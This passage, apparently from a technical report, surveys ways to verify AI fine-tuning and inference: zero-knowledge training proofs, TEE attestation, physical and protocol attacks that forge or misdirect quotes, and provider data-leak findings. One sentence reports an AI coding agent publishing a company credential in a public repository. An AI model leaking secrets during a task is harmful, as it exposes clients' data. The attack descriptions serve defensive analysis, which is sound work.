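In the public mode, a shared random seed determines which records enter each batch. The verifier can regenerate the list and check that the trainer used those records. In the private mode, the trainer draws the records inside the proof and shows that they belong to the tree without revealing which ones they are. The trainer can also prove that each category of records stayed below a limit, such as 5 percent medical records per pass.

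The hospital already knows its own records, so it could use the public mode and choose the seed itself. The private mode suits a trainer with a secret dataset. If that trainer also picks the secret seed, it can try several and keep the one that produces the data order it prefers. Choi and colleagues tried to limit this by deriving the seed from the data.

Each step proof checks AdamW's equations and compares the constants, the learning-rate schedule and the adapter sizes with the published settings. When Akgül and colleagues raised the learning rate or changed β₂ during a run, the proofs failed. The check allows a small tolerance because the proof uses whole numbers and an approximate softmax. Akgül and colleagues argue that limits at every step prevent a trainer from exploiting this tolerance. But a limit on each step doesn't rule out thousands of small errors in the same direction, a problem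 that is also unresolved for AFTUNE.

The system links the steps with a chain of hashes:

hₜ₊₁ = H(hₜ ‖ H(Δₜ) ‖ ηₜ ‖ metaₜ)

Here Δₜ is the change to the adapters, ηₜ is the learning rate, and metaₜ includes the step number and a commitment to the batch. The trainer then combines the proofs in pairs. Each combined proof shows that both parts are valid and that the second begins at the hash where the first ended. Reducing 10,000 proofs to one took about 14 rounds and 8.7 minutes on four GPUs. A laptop checked the final proof, which was about 4 MB, in 181 milliseconds.

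Proving a step with 2,048-token records took 16.8 seconds at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16, on a server with two to four 80 GB GPUs. Doubling the record length to 4,096 tokens raised the rank-8 time to 40 seconds. The private mode added 6.4 percent. Fine-tuning in the proof's whole-number arithmetic raised perplexity by 2 to 3 percent.

These times are hard to interpret because Akgül and colleagues name neither the base model nor the software that generated the proofs. They report measurements for the step proofs, both ways of drawing batches, the category ceilings and combining proofs. They simulated the participants in training spread over many devices and emulated the costs of checks on a blockchain. They also outline proofs for training on human preferences and for removing records from a finished model, but report no results for either.

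The design assumes a public starting model and a private dataset. The hospital's situation is the reverse, so the provider would also need the proofs to hide the frozen weights.

### The cost of a whole run

Over its three passes, the hospital's job processes 300,000 records. Akgül and colleagues used batches of 64, which would divide the job into 4,688 steps. At rank 8, the proofs would take

4,688 × 16.8 s ≈ 79,000 s,

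or about 22 hours. With VeriLoRA's single-record steps and its smallest model, they would take

300,000 × 122 s ≈ 37 million s,

or about 14 months on one GPU:

| Measured step | Steps | Proving only | With all commitments repeated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning, rank 8 | 4,688 | 22 hours | – |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning, rank 16 | 4,688 | 41 hours | – |
| VeriLoRA, LLaMA-3.2-3B | 300,000 | 14 months | 2.6 years |
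| VeriLoRA, OPT-13B | 300,000 | 2.4 years | 7.6 years |

The last column is an upper estimate because the provider could reuse its commitments to the frozen weights. Larger batches might also reduce VeriLoRA's total, but Liao and colleagues measured only a batch size of one.

If each proof by Akgül and colleagues covers 64 records, their system uses less than a hundredth of VeriLoRA's GPU time per record. A small base model could explain part of the difference. VeriLoRA's figures are safer to plan with because they come from named models and published code.

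Once the provider has recorded the run, it can prove different steps on different GPUs at the same time, so 100 GPUs would finish in a little over four days instead of 14 months. The total GPU time would stay the same.

The provider could also prove only a random sample of steps. By the formula used for AFTUNE's blocks, 29 checks have a 95 percent chance of catching a provider that falsified a tenth of the run. With VeriLoRA's smallest model, 29 proofs would take about an hour, or a little over two hours including the commitments. The provider would still have to commit to the adapters and the optimizer's memory after every step, and do so before learning which steps the hospital had chosen.

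### Proving a result instead of the training

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves one forward pass through the finished model on a 512-token challenge and the calculation of the model's error on that text, so the work of proving doesn't depend on the length of the run. Although the paper's title describes the method as a proof of training, the proof doesn't cover any backward pass, optimizer update or training data.

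The auditor fixes the measure and an acceptable range before the trainer commits to the weights, and chooses the text only afterward, so the trainer cannot prepare for the test. The trainer then proves the committed model's error on that text. The auditor can also ask for a comparison with an earlier version of the model.

For four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, proving took 41 to 59 seconds on an A100, and checking took less than half a second. Committing to the weights, which the trainer does once per model, took another 138 to 206 seconds. For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving took 131 seconds. Liang and colleagues estimated these totals by timing the main operations separately on synthetic data and adding up the times.

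The paper compares these times with Kaizen's 882 seconds per iteration and concludes that the new method is more efficient. However, the two systems prove different things. Kaizen's time is for proving a training update, whereas the new test checks only that a model's error is low enough, so a model from any source could pass it.

The hospital could use the test on discharge letters it had kept out of the training data. In published results that Liang and colleagues cite, adapting a model to biomedical text reduced its error on such text from 1.32 to 0.99. A relabelled base model would probably fail a threshold set between those two values. A model given only a sixth of the agreed training might pass, and the test would miss a backdoor unless one of the letters happened to contain its trigger. The hospital would also want many challenges, since 512 tokens hold only one or two letters. Proving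 a hundred of them one at a time would take 68 to 98 minutes for models of this size.

### Sampling the steps of very large runs

Sampling becomes unavoidable for the largest models, whose training can involve thousands of GPUs. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a design for pre-training, the initial training of a model from random weights. They want governments to be able to check limits on training without seeing a developer's secrets. Nobody has built the system yet. It would work as follows:

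1. The developer publishes a combined hash of the model's architecture, the dataset and the starting weights.
2. The developer proves one complete step on records that the auditor has chosen at random.
3. At every later step, the GPUs hash six intermediate arrays per layer and add the results to a public chain.
4. Once the auditor has frozen the chain, it picks a step, an array and some random entries in it.
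5. The developer reruns that step from stored weights and proves that the chosen entries follow from the committed inputs.

The proofs would cover the floating-point arithmetic that the GPUs performed, including its rounding, whereas VeriLoRA and Verifiable Fine-Tuning both prove a whole-number version. Each proof could also update a running total of the computation used and show that the total stayed below a declared limit.

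For a model with 405 billion parameters, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the record would slow training by 2 to 10 percent, mostly because the GPUs would have to run deterministically. Storing the weights from the last 100 steps would take 81 TB. To answer challenges about older steps, the developer would have to store far more weights or rerun the training from a saved checkpoint.

The design gives up the guarantee that every operation was correct. If 1 percent of the entries in an array are false, 4,605 random checks all miss them with a probability of

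0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵ ≈ 10⁻²⁰.

If one entry in a million is false, the same checks find it less than 0.5 percent of the time, and only if the auditor has picked the right step and array. The method is therefore suited to catching a developer that trains far more than it declared, but it could easily miss a small, deliberate change to the weights.

It also depends on hardware, which a proof alone does not. A developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never took place, so the auditor installs a device that records the traffic between the developer's machines. A later proof has to match both this traffic and the developer's hashes. The device can't record traffic between GPUs inside the same machine.

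Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working prototype to take about three years and list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving a backward pass for a model with at least a million parameters. Kaizen and VeriLoRA have done this for larger models using whole-number arithmetic, so the difficulty is presumably the floating-point arithmetic. The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers. It also wouldn't transfer easily to the hospital's job, because LoRA fine-tuning may run on a single machine, with no traffic between machines for the auditor to record.

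## When the hardware or the connection cannot be trusted

Proving a whole fine-tuning run can take months of GPU time, while producing a TDX quote and a GPU report takes about a second. Hardware attestation is therefore the practical choice for most jobs, but it assumes that nobody attacks the running machine. Whether the hospital can accept that depends on whom it suspects.

### Who can reach the machine

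In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) describes a TEE as separating the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it. The separation is incomplete because the company that runs the chip usually also has physical access to it. Memory encryption gives some protection against passive physical attacks, such as offline analysis of memory chips. But in *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) point out that Intel and AMD both exclude active tampering with a running server.

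According to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, one of the 2025 attacks costs $1,000 and takes 15 minutes. But an outsider would first have to get past the data centre's guards and biometric checks, then install equipment on a live system and retrieve the data, which is hard to do without several people knowing. A cloud employee can get in more easily, and even brief access could be enough.

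A provider that owns its servers faces none of these obstacles. It can take a machine out of the rack and work on it for weeks without anyone outside the company finding out.

Many AI companies rent their servers, which helps the hospital because the cloud company guards the hardware and has little reason to risk its reputation by helping one customer cheat. But a quote contains no evidence of where the processor is. An AI company could claim to use a well-known cloud and answer the hospital's questions from a server in its own office.

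| Suspect | Access to the hardware | What a valid quote is worth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outsider | Has to break into the data centre | Strong evidence |
| Cloud employee | Depends on the data centre's controls | Strong evidence if the controls work |
| Provider that rents its servers | None, if the cloud company keeps it out | Strong evidence if the client can confirm where the server is |
| Provider that owns its servers | Unlimited | Weak evidence against deliberate fraud |

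Even in the last case, a quote would expose a provider that loaded the wrong weights by mistake or switched to a cheaper model when its servers were busy, as long as the approved software hashes the weights. To get around the quote, the provider would have to tamper with hardware and forge evidence, which would be hard to explain as an accident.

### What the 2025 attacks obtained

Two attacks published in 2025 showed that a person with physical access to a server needs little money to attack it. Both use a small device placed between the server's processor and its memory.

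Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand equipment, whereas earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. On a fully patched Intel server with Intel's best attestation status, "UpToDate", they extracted the Provisioning Certification Key, which certifies the key that signs TDX quotes. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted a signing key that belonged to a program running inside a confidential virtual machine, rather than the key that signs AMD's attestation reports. Losing such a key would still be serious for a service that signs a receipt for each answer, such as Duddu and He's.

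Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the affected processors as the 4th and 5th generations of Xeon Scalable and the Xeon 6, which use DDR5, the newer type of server memory.

Battering RAM, an attack by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, affects servers with older DDR4 memory. According to KU Leuven, the device it uses costs less than 50 euros, and the attacker needs only limited access to the server's motherboard. Intel (2025) acknowledges that the method lets an attacker read and write memory that SGX protects, including attestation keys. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* credits several of the same researchers with a method that could compromise the confidentiality and integrity of SEV-SNP machines. Write access matters for attestation because an attacker could use it to change what a program does after the hardware has measured the program.

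Intel and AMD responded similarly to both attacks. Intel said that its promised protection did not cover physical attacks of this kind and that it would not issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations, for the same reason. The Battering RAM team confirmed to SecurityWeek that software and firmware updates can't fix the problem.

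This position is consistent with the companies' published documents, but it doesn't fit how many services use the hardware. Chuang and colleagues observe that server TEEs rely on the operator for physical security, while many applications adopt them so that users don't have to trust the operator. They advise that users must make sure they trust their cloud provider.

### Why a leaked signing key is worse than one leaked secret

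An attacker who steals a key that can certify quotes can produce evidence for computations that never took place. Such a key is far more valuable than a patient's record stolen from a protected machine, where the harm is limited to that record, or the key for one encrypted connection, where the harm is limited to whatever passes over that connection.

Suppose the provider extracts such a key from one of its own servers, then writes the hospital's letters with a cheaper model on ordinary machines and uses the key to forge quotes. The quotes would pass every check the hospital normally makes, because their signatures lead back to Intel's root certificate, the patch level is current, and nobody has revoked the key. The provider can fill in the hospital's nonce and the expected measurements, since it controls everything the signature covers.

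The GPU's report doesn't prevent this, because the software that is supposed to tie the report to the right machine may not be running. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this with a language model chat service that ran without any TEE protection but passed NVIDIA's attestation using a report from a different computer.

A forger can also fake a quote for a fine-tuning job by entering the right hashes for the base model, the settings and the hospital's dataset. AFTUNE has the same weakness because its checks run in a TEE on the provider's premises. A provider that can forge that TEE's quote can report that every block passed.

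The forged quotes verify anywhere, for anyone who accepts Intel's root, until Intel revokes the certificate. Intel can do that only after it learns of the theft, and a provider that stole the key from its own server won't report it. Revocation also casts doubt on old evidence. An auditor who checks a fine-tuning report a year later can't tell whether the genuine machine signed it before the theft or a forger signed it afterwards, unless an independent party, such as a public log, recorded the report at the time.

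Some attacks don't require physical access. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used software alone to extract the root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. An attacker with that secret can forge attestation reports for any firmware version.

### A genuine quote on the wrong connection

Attestation can also fail when the hardware works and the chip maker's keys are safe. The hospital needs to know that its connection ends inside the machine described in the quote. Several products try to establish this with attested TLS, which sends the quote during the handshake, the opening exchange where the client and server agree on encryption keys.

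Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) formally analyzed this approach in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, which they presented in July at a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. They used ProVerif, a tool like the Tamarin Prover, to test seven ways of tying a quote to a handshake. Each put a random number from the client, the server's public key, a key derived early in the handshake, or some combination of these into the quote. All seven failed because a client could accept a quote from a genuine machine while connected to a different one.

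The cause is partly timing. A TLS handshake produces several keys in turn. The last key, which encrypts the client's data, depends on messages from the end of the handshake, so a quote made earlier can't cover it. Sardar and colleagues conclude that attestation during the handshake can tie the quote to an intermediate key at best.

What the attacker needs depends on what the quote covers. If it covers only the client's random number, the attacker only has to place itself between the client and a genuine machine, which is easy for a provider that runs the network. If the quote covers the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key. It might get this through a bug in the protected software, or because someone outside the TEE created the key and supplied it. A hospital that relies on a quote covering the public key is therefore trusting the approved software to create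 the private key inside the TEE and keep it there.

Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, found a related problem in attested TLS protocols that replace the server's usual certificate with a quote. The client learns what software the server runs but not whose server it is, so an attacker can redirect the client to any machine that runs the same software in a TEE. An attacker who has compromised one such machine can use it against every client. Physical attacks like TEE.fail make this more serious, since an attacker could buy a server and compromise it.

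### Affected products and the proposed fix

The July analysis names Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI; Contrast, from Edgeless Systems; Meta's AI service; and a demonstration program from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group. NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected on both AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX. In slides from March, Sardar (2026) notes that the security company Trail of Bits had already reviewed Meta's system extensively, though without formal methods.

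The vendors have responded at different speeds. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, give a timeline that begins with a private disclosure in October 2025. The Consortium archived its program in July 2026. Another affected company, Privasys, moved to attestation after the handshake in September. Sardar and colleagues concluded that Contrast and Meta's service were still vulnerable that month, although Edgeless Systems had published two security advisories.

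The original flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, higher than the scores of several published attacks on TEE hardware. Sardar and colleagues take this as a sign that attested TLS is one of the weakest parts of confidential computing. The comparison is of limited use because TEE.fail has no score. The chip makers ruled that attack outside the scope of their security promises, so the missing score doesn't indicate how much harm it can do.

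The proposed remedy is to attest immediately after an ordinary TLS handshake, when all the keys exist. Sardar (2026), in *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation*, adds that the client must send no sensitive data until the evidence has passed verification. The client can also repeat the check later, which is useful when the software or the model changes during a connection that stays open for hours.

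An extra exchange of messages probably adds little time compared with attestation itself. In a preliminary test that Sardar reports, an engineer at Edgeless Systems measured a median of 1,020 milliseconds to set up a TLS session and produce evidence on TDX, and 140 milliseconds on SEV-SNP. Checking the TDX evidence took another 340 milliseconds. Opening a basic network connection to a neighbouring machine took less than 2 milliseconds, although a connection between continents would take much longer.

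The IETF's SEAT working group hasn't settled on a protocol. As of late September 2026, the group had adopted one document, on security goals and use cases, according to the IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* listing. One proposal for attestation during the handshake and another for attestation after it were both still drafts by individuals. Sardar and colleagues favour attestation after the handshake, so their call for developers to switch urgently also supports their side of this choice. The group's charter may help that side, because it forbids changes to TLS's existing messages or key derivation. Sardar argues that attestation during the handshake needs such changes to be secure for confidential computing.

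TLSLatch, by Gu and colleagues, attests each connection's temporary key material and is designed to avoid the extra delay. The client checks the quote during the ordinary handshake and holds back its last handshake message until the check succeeds. Sardar and colleagues tested seven ways of tying a quote to a connection, but not this one, so their result doesn't show whether it is secure.

A quote or receipt for each answer would limit the damage from a misdirected connection. If the genuine machine signs the hashes of the question and the letter, an attacker in the middle can't replace the letter with one from a cheaper model without the hospital noticing. The attacker could still read the patient's file in transit.

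### What each defence adds, and whom the client must trust

Each defence answers a particular failure, and some of them require the verifier to trust someone new:

| Failure | Defence | New party to trust | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A known stolen key or firmware flaw | Revocation and firmware updates | None, but the chip maker must act quickly | Thefts that nobody reports |
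| Attacks on encrypted memory | Stronger memory encryption | None | Servers already in use |
| A server in the suspect's hands | Proof of Cloud | The cloud company | Fraud by the cloud company |
| A server in the suspect's hands | TEE Anchor | The organisation that endorses the chip | Fraud or poor security at that organisation |
| A flaw in one maker's chips | Evidence from two makers | The second chip maker | Attacks that work on both |
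| A quote from a different machine than the connection | Attestation after the handshake | None | Forged quotes |

Firmware updates can fix flaws in the software that runs on a chip, but they did not stop TEE.fail. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no update can change how its current processors encrypt memory.

Stronger encryption therefore requires new chips. Intel's earlier version of SGX for personal computers used a form of encryption that resisted such attacks, but it protected only up to 512 MB, far too little for the hospital's model. The server version gave up some protection to support up to 1 TB. Intel offers an integrity mode on 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors and recommends it as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. It doesn't present the mode as a defence against TEE.fail, which affects both generations.

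The memory attacks require someone to open the server, so evidence of where the server is can partly make up for this weakness. Rezabek and colleagues' version, Proof of Cloud, combines the TDX quote with a second signed report from a TPM, a security component that records how a computer started. The cloud company certifies the TPM. The verifier uses overlapping measurements in the two reports to confirm that both came from the same machine. Without this check, a provider could combine a quote from a server in its own office with a TPM report from a real data centre.

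The team built a prototype on Intel servers in Google's cloud. It doesn't yet work with SEV-SNP, because AMD's report lacks registers for software that loads after launch. If an attacker breaks the link to the TPM, the client still has the ordinary quote. Rezabek and colleagues assume that a cloud company would lose more from a damaged reputation than it could gain by attacking its own servers. This is plausible for a large company with thousands of customers, but less so for a small one whose main customer is the provider.

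*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) does a similar job without a TPM, using the unique identity number that each processor already has. An organisation signs a certificate for the number of every processor it manages, and the verifier compares the certificate with the number in the attestation evidence. This works even against forged quotes, because the chip maker's certificate ties a stolen key to the processor it came from. A provider that took a key from a server in its office could forge the measurements, but the evidence would still contain the wrong number.

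In Sakurai's tests, the comparison added about 5 milliseconds to the check of a TDX quote, whereas the TPM reports in Proof of Cloud take about 300 to 550 milliseconds. The organisation can also revoke its own certificates without waiting for the chip maker, and it has to do so when it sells a server. If it buys a used server, a previous owner might have extracted the key, so Sakurai suggests resetting the machine's attestation data before putting it into service.

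Intel and AMD have narrower versions of the same idea. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let an owner sign a statement that particular Intel machines belong to it. AMD issues signing keys to cloud companies that register with it, so an attestation report shows which company's machine produced it.

Using servers from two chip makers helps when a flaw affects only one of them. The provider could run the same question on an Intel server and an AMD server, with the same type of GPU and deterministic software, and the hospital would accept the letter only if both quotes covered the same text. A forger would then need keys from both makers. But in the worst case the provider owns both servers, and researchers have attacked both makers' memory encryption. Using two servers also weakens confidentiality, because the patient's file is on both machines and a leak from either exposes it.

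When a hospital's provider owns the servers, whether these defences help the hospital depends on who endorses the hardware. If the provider signs its own TEE Anchor certificates, the hospital is still relying on the word of the party it suspects. An independent data centre could sign them instead, as long as it keeps the provider's staff away from the machines. If nobody independent controls the hardware, the hospital needs evidence that doesn't depend on trusting that hardware, such as a zero-knowledge proof or an auditor's re-run of a sample of the letters elsewhere.

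## What commercial services attest today

Several companies now sell hardware attestation, mostly as a way to keep prompts private. Their evidence therefore covers the machine and its software better than it covers the model that produced the answer.

### Apple, Google and Meta

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for the user's device. The device can check a signed measurement of a server before sending it a prompt, and Apple publishes its server images in a transparency log. According to *OpenPcc*, outsiders can use the log to confirm which software is running, but they can't rebuild it, because Apple has released only part of the source code and build process. The check also relies on trusting Apple, which runs the service and makes and certifies the servers' chips. An outside company relays the traffic, so someone who breaks into a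 server can't link a prompt to a user's network address.

Google's Private AI Compute combines AMD SEV-SNP with TPUs, Google's own AI processors. Google has published neither source code nor binaries, so an outsider who receives a valid measurement can't determine which software it corresponds to. *OpenPcc* is inconsistent about whom the client must trust. Its text names Google as both operator and root of trust, but its comparison table lists the two roles as separate for Google's service. AMD's role in the hardware may explain the table, although Google supplies the TPUs and their certificates.

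Meta's Private Processing lets WhatsApp users apply Meta AI to their messages. The LessWrong post *private ai clouds are the future of inference* quotes Meta's promise that "no one, not even Meta or WhatsApp" can read those messages. The promise covers confidentiality but not which model answers. Sardar and colleagues considered Meta's service among those still vulnerable in September to a genuine attestation quote being presented on the wrong connection.

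Apple's and Meta's services answer requests from those companies' own products, so the hospital couldn't use them to run its discharge-letter model.

### Services a business can buy

On 16 September 2026 the Canadian developer Cohere added hardware protection to Model Vault, which gives each client its own deployment of a Cohere model. As Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, the service runs on Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP with NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode, at the same price as the ordinary version. Cohere registers its reference values with Intel Trust Authority, so Intel, rather than Cohere, checks the machine against them. Cohere plans to open the whole serving stack to outside auditors, but until it does, clients have to trust Cohere's account of what the registered software does.

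A Cohere director told Kerner that every inference returns an attestation report covering the hardware, software and security policies. Kerner found it unclear whether verification happens for each request or only when the machine starts. If it happens only at startup, the service could attach the same report to every answer, and that report would not contain a hash of any particular answer.

OpenAI is further behind. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 25 November the company began a pilot with a small group of business customers, in what it calls attested confidential environments. The feature is still in alpha and has no published price, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (凤凰网, 2026).

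The same report describes an Anthropic scheme called EFS, which stores a business customer's data in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's keys. This limits who can read the data but gives no evidence of which model ran. Anthropic has published the design for attested inference that it wrote with Pattern Labs, but no code or binaries for it.

Smaller companies sell attested access to open-weight models. Tinfoil runs each model in a TEE with its own dedicated GPU and encrypts the client's data until it reaches that GPU. Phala's *Private Inference* describes a gateway to several such providers, including Tinfoil and NEAR AI. Wherever the gateway sends a request, the client gets an attestation report for the gateway, a signed receipt, and a reference to the attested session between the gateway and the machine behind it. For models on Phala's own machines, the client's connection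 to the gateway and the gateway's connection to the model each use a TLS key that a TDX quote covers.

| Service | What the evidence covers | Public software | Source of the reference values | What the client receives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Server hardware and software image | Server images and part of the source | Apple | Evidence about the server, before it sends a prompt |
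| Google Private AI Compute | Server hardware and software | None | Google | Evidence about the server, before it sends a prompt |
| Cohere Model Vault | Hardware, software and security policies | Planned | Cohere, registered with Intel | A report with every answer, according to Cohere |
| Phala | Gateway, and the session with the model's machine | Source code | Hashes of the public code | A signed receipt, a gateway report and a session reference |

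### Whether the evidence names the model

None of these entries is a hash of the weights. A software measurement can cover the weights indirectly, if the provider packages them in the measured image or the measured program checks their hash when it loads them. The client has to read the code to find out whether either is true, and Google's and Cohere's code isn't public.

Red Hat and Tinfoil have worked on a design that deals with the model more directly. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes how the model's owner encrypts and signs the weights as a container image, the standard format for packaging cloud software. The owner releases the decryption key only after checking the TEE's evidence. The client separately checks that the TEE will run the approved model and serving code. This would suit a closed model like the hospital's, because the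 client could identify the model without reading its weights. Red Hat presented the design as work in progress, not a supported product.

A receipt can also look more informative than it is. Phala's *OpenAI: GPT-5.5* lists the model with a receipt, a gateway report and an "attested upstream", on Intel TDX. OpenAI doesn't distribute the model's weights, so it presumably runs on servers OpenAI controls. In that case, the gateway's report shows that approved software forwarded the question and returned the response it received. The client would still have to find out which machine the upstream evidence describes and whether that evidence identifies a model.

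### Attested fine-tuning

All the services above sell inference. Evidence of how a model was fine-tuned comes mostly from research prototypes such as PAL*M, AFTUNE and VeriLoRA. FlashProve, which covers inference, is also a prototype.

A client with an open-weight model could partly attest its own fine-tuning on rented hardware. It could start a confidential virtual machine with a protected GPU, install its own training software and include the hashing steps from PAL*M. Because the client built the software, it would know exactly which software the measurement represents, and it would need the quote only to rule out interference by the machine's owner.

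The hospital can't do this with a closed model unless the developer agrees to send encrypted weights to a TEE the hospital has rented. The key-release method in the Red Hat and Tinfoil design could in principle support that. The developer would first have to approve the training software, since a program that can read the weights could also copy them out of the TEE.

### How ready the technology is

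In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting AI models in use. The highest of the four ratings, "currently deployable", means a major provider already uses the underlying technology in production. The next, "near-term", means the technology exists but needs integration or scaling up, which Ansari expects to take roughly two to three years. Fifteen of the twenty have commercial technology in production. This is a low bar, and Ansari separately assesses how well each mechanism would resist cheating.

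By these definitions, attested inference falls between the two levels. Protected processors and GPUs are in production, and Cohere's launch came six days after the date on Ansari's paper. Proving the claim the hospital cares about, that this letter came from those weights, still requires integration work. A provider has to hash the weights, sign a receipt for each answer and publish enough code for outsiders to interpret the measurements. Apple, Google and Cohere all publish too little code for that.

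Ansari's ratings also assume that the deployer, the company that runs the model, is cooperative and that users have low to medium capability. None of the twenty mechanisms was adequate against a deployer with a state's resources. The ratings are one researcher's judgement. A second rater who repeated seven of them agreed on five and was one level more cautious on the other two.

### What Dragos found

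Recent findings about inference providers help explain why clients want evidence. OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests to many providers through one API, lets clients ask for Zero Data Retention, which means a provider should not routinely store a prompt or an answer after processing the request. In November 2026 the industrial security company Dragos published a test of how well providers keep such promises.

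Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, describes seeding two million prompts with canary tokens, which are fake secrets that raise an alarm when someone uses them. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), each prompt contained a unique web link and login keys for an empty Amazon cloud account. If anyone opened the link or tried a key, Dragos could tell which prompt they had read.

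Attackers had stolen data from inside three providers, in one case since mid-July, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes the largest breach, in which the thief took every test request sent during a few short periods in late October. The provider had rejected some of these requests before any model ran, so the thief must have been copying traffic where it entered the provider's systems.

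Prompts also leaked without a break-in. On one marketplace, sellers offered models at the lowest prices, turned on logging and collected the prompts. Another routing service forwarded some of its traffic to that marketplace without telling its customers, and says it has since stopped. A Chinese AI lab, which Dragos didn't name, opened the links in more than half of the test prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention. Prompts sent to American companies that host the lab's models set off the same activity.

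All these figures are minimums, since Dragos had no way to detect someone who copied a prompt and left its secrets alone.

In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers*, OpenRouter (2026) announced that it had removed three providers and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (each is one provider's access point for one model), some as a precaution. It is adapting the Dragos test for regular use and checking network paths for undisclosed forwarding. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. Its August privacy policy, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, disclaims control over how the models handle clients' inputs.

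Together AI, another provider, published its own notice. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* reports that an AI coding agent published one of the company's credentials in a public code repository. Someone outside the company used the credential to copy samples of clients' prompts from June and July, and tried to use secrets found in them.

Two companies that sell attested inference also had break-ins. OpenRouter hadn't named the three removed providers by 1 December, but Miller reports that one was apparently Phala, which sells only TEE-based inference. The breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection, and the attack also involved a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE. Miller concludes that a properly used TEE should have stopped the theft.

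NEAR AI had the protection turned on when it was attacked. Its *Security Incident Report* (2026) says that an intruder gained control of an inference server by exploiting a flaw in SGLang, the program that served the models. On 8 November the intruder could have watched the server process requests, including those in confidential mode. The intruder also downloaded account details for about 100 users from another system.

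### Evidence of substitution

Dragos mostly tested who read the prompts. There is less evidence about which model answered them, and most of it comes from the audits described earlier, by Gao and colleagues and by Karvonen and colleagues. Both audits found Llama services that differed from the reference model, but neither shows that a provider swapped the model on purpose.

The Dragos tests did reveal two changes to the service itself. One seller adds about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt, so the model answers a different input from the one the client sent. When Dragos traced about 2,000 network paths, it also found several hundred systems it couldn't identify. A client whose request passes through one of them may not know which company is running the model.

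### Which cases a quote would have exposed

Suppose each client had required a valid quote tied to its connection and had encrypted its prompts with a key that existed only inside the TEE.

| Case | Would the quote have helped? |
| --- | --- |
| Thief copying traffic at the provider's entrance | Yes. The thief would have collected encrypted text |
| Undisclosed forwarding to another seller | Yes, unless the other machine ran the same approved software in a TEE |
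| Phala's server in bypass mode | Yes, if the evidence covered that setting and the client checked it |
| Llama services that deviated from the reference | Only if the quote or receipt covered the weights and the prompt template |
| 1,000 hidden tokens in every prompt | Only if the measured software was known not to add them, or a receipt covered the full input |
| Providers that kept or passed on prompts | Only if someone had read the code behind the measurement |
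| Intruder at NEAR AI | No. The flaw was in software that the measurement approved |

Requiring a quote would have helped most against theft in transit and hidden forwarding, for which a quote covering only the machine is enough. To detect a substituted model, the client would need the hash of the weights, which the commercial evidence described above does not include.

Where the answer depends on someone reading the code, the client relies on a small group of people. Miller knows of one professional audit of the software behind Phala's and NEAR AI's services, a 2025 review by the company zkSecurity of a shared component called dstack. Volunteers do most of the other reviewing. One volunteer group, teemoon, had reviewed every NEAR AI image since July. In August it reported that SGLang's control functions required no password, but it missed the two flaws that the intruder later used.

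Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's, also missed a weakness at Venice, which resells private inference. Venice's servers handle the key used to encrypt each answer, so an insider could replace that key and read the answer.

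## What a valid attestation leaves unproved

Even if the reviewers have missed nothing, nobody has tampered with the hardware, and every signature and proof the hospital receives is valid, the hospital still doesn't know whether the discharge letters are safe to send. It knows only that the provider fine-tuned the agreed base model on the hospital's records and used the resulting weights to generate each letter, apart from any deviations small enough to pass the tolerances.

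### Whether the model behaves well

A hash identifies a set of weights but carries no information about how the model behaves. The provider could follow the contract exactly and still deliver a model that recommends the wrong dose of a blood thinner for patients with kidney disease. That model's fine-tuning report would be as valid as a good model's. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) found that when the weights are secret, valid proofs need not even show that a model as substantial as the one advertised did the work.

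The best available reply is to test the model and tie the score to its hash. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to do this when the developer won't reveal its weights and the auditor won't reveal its questions:

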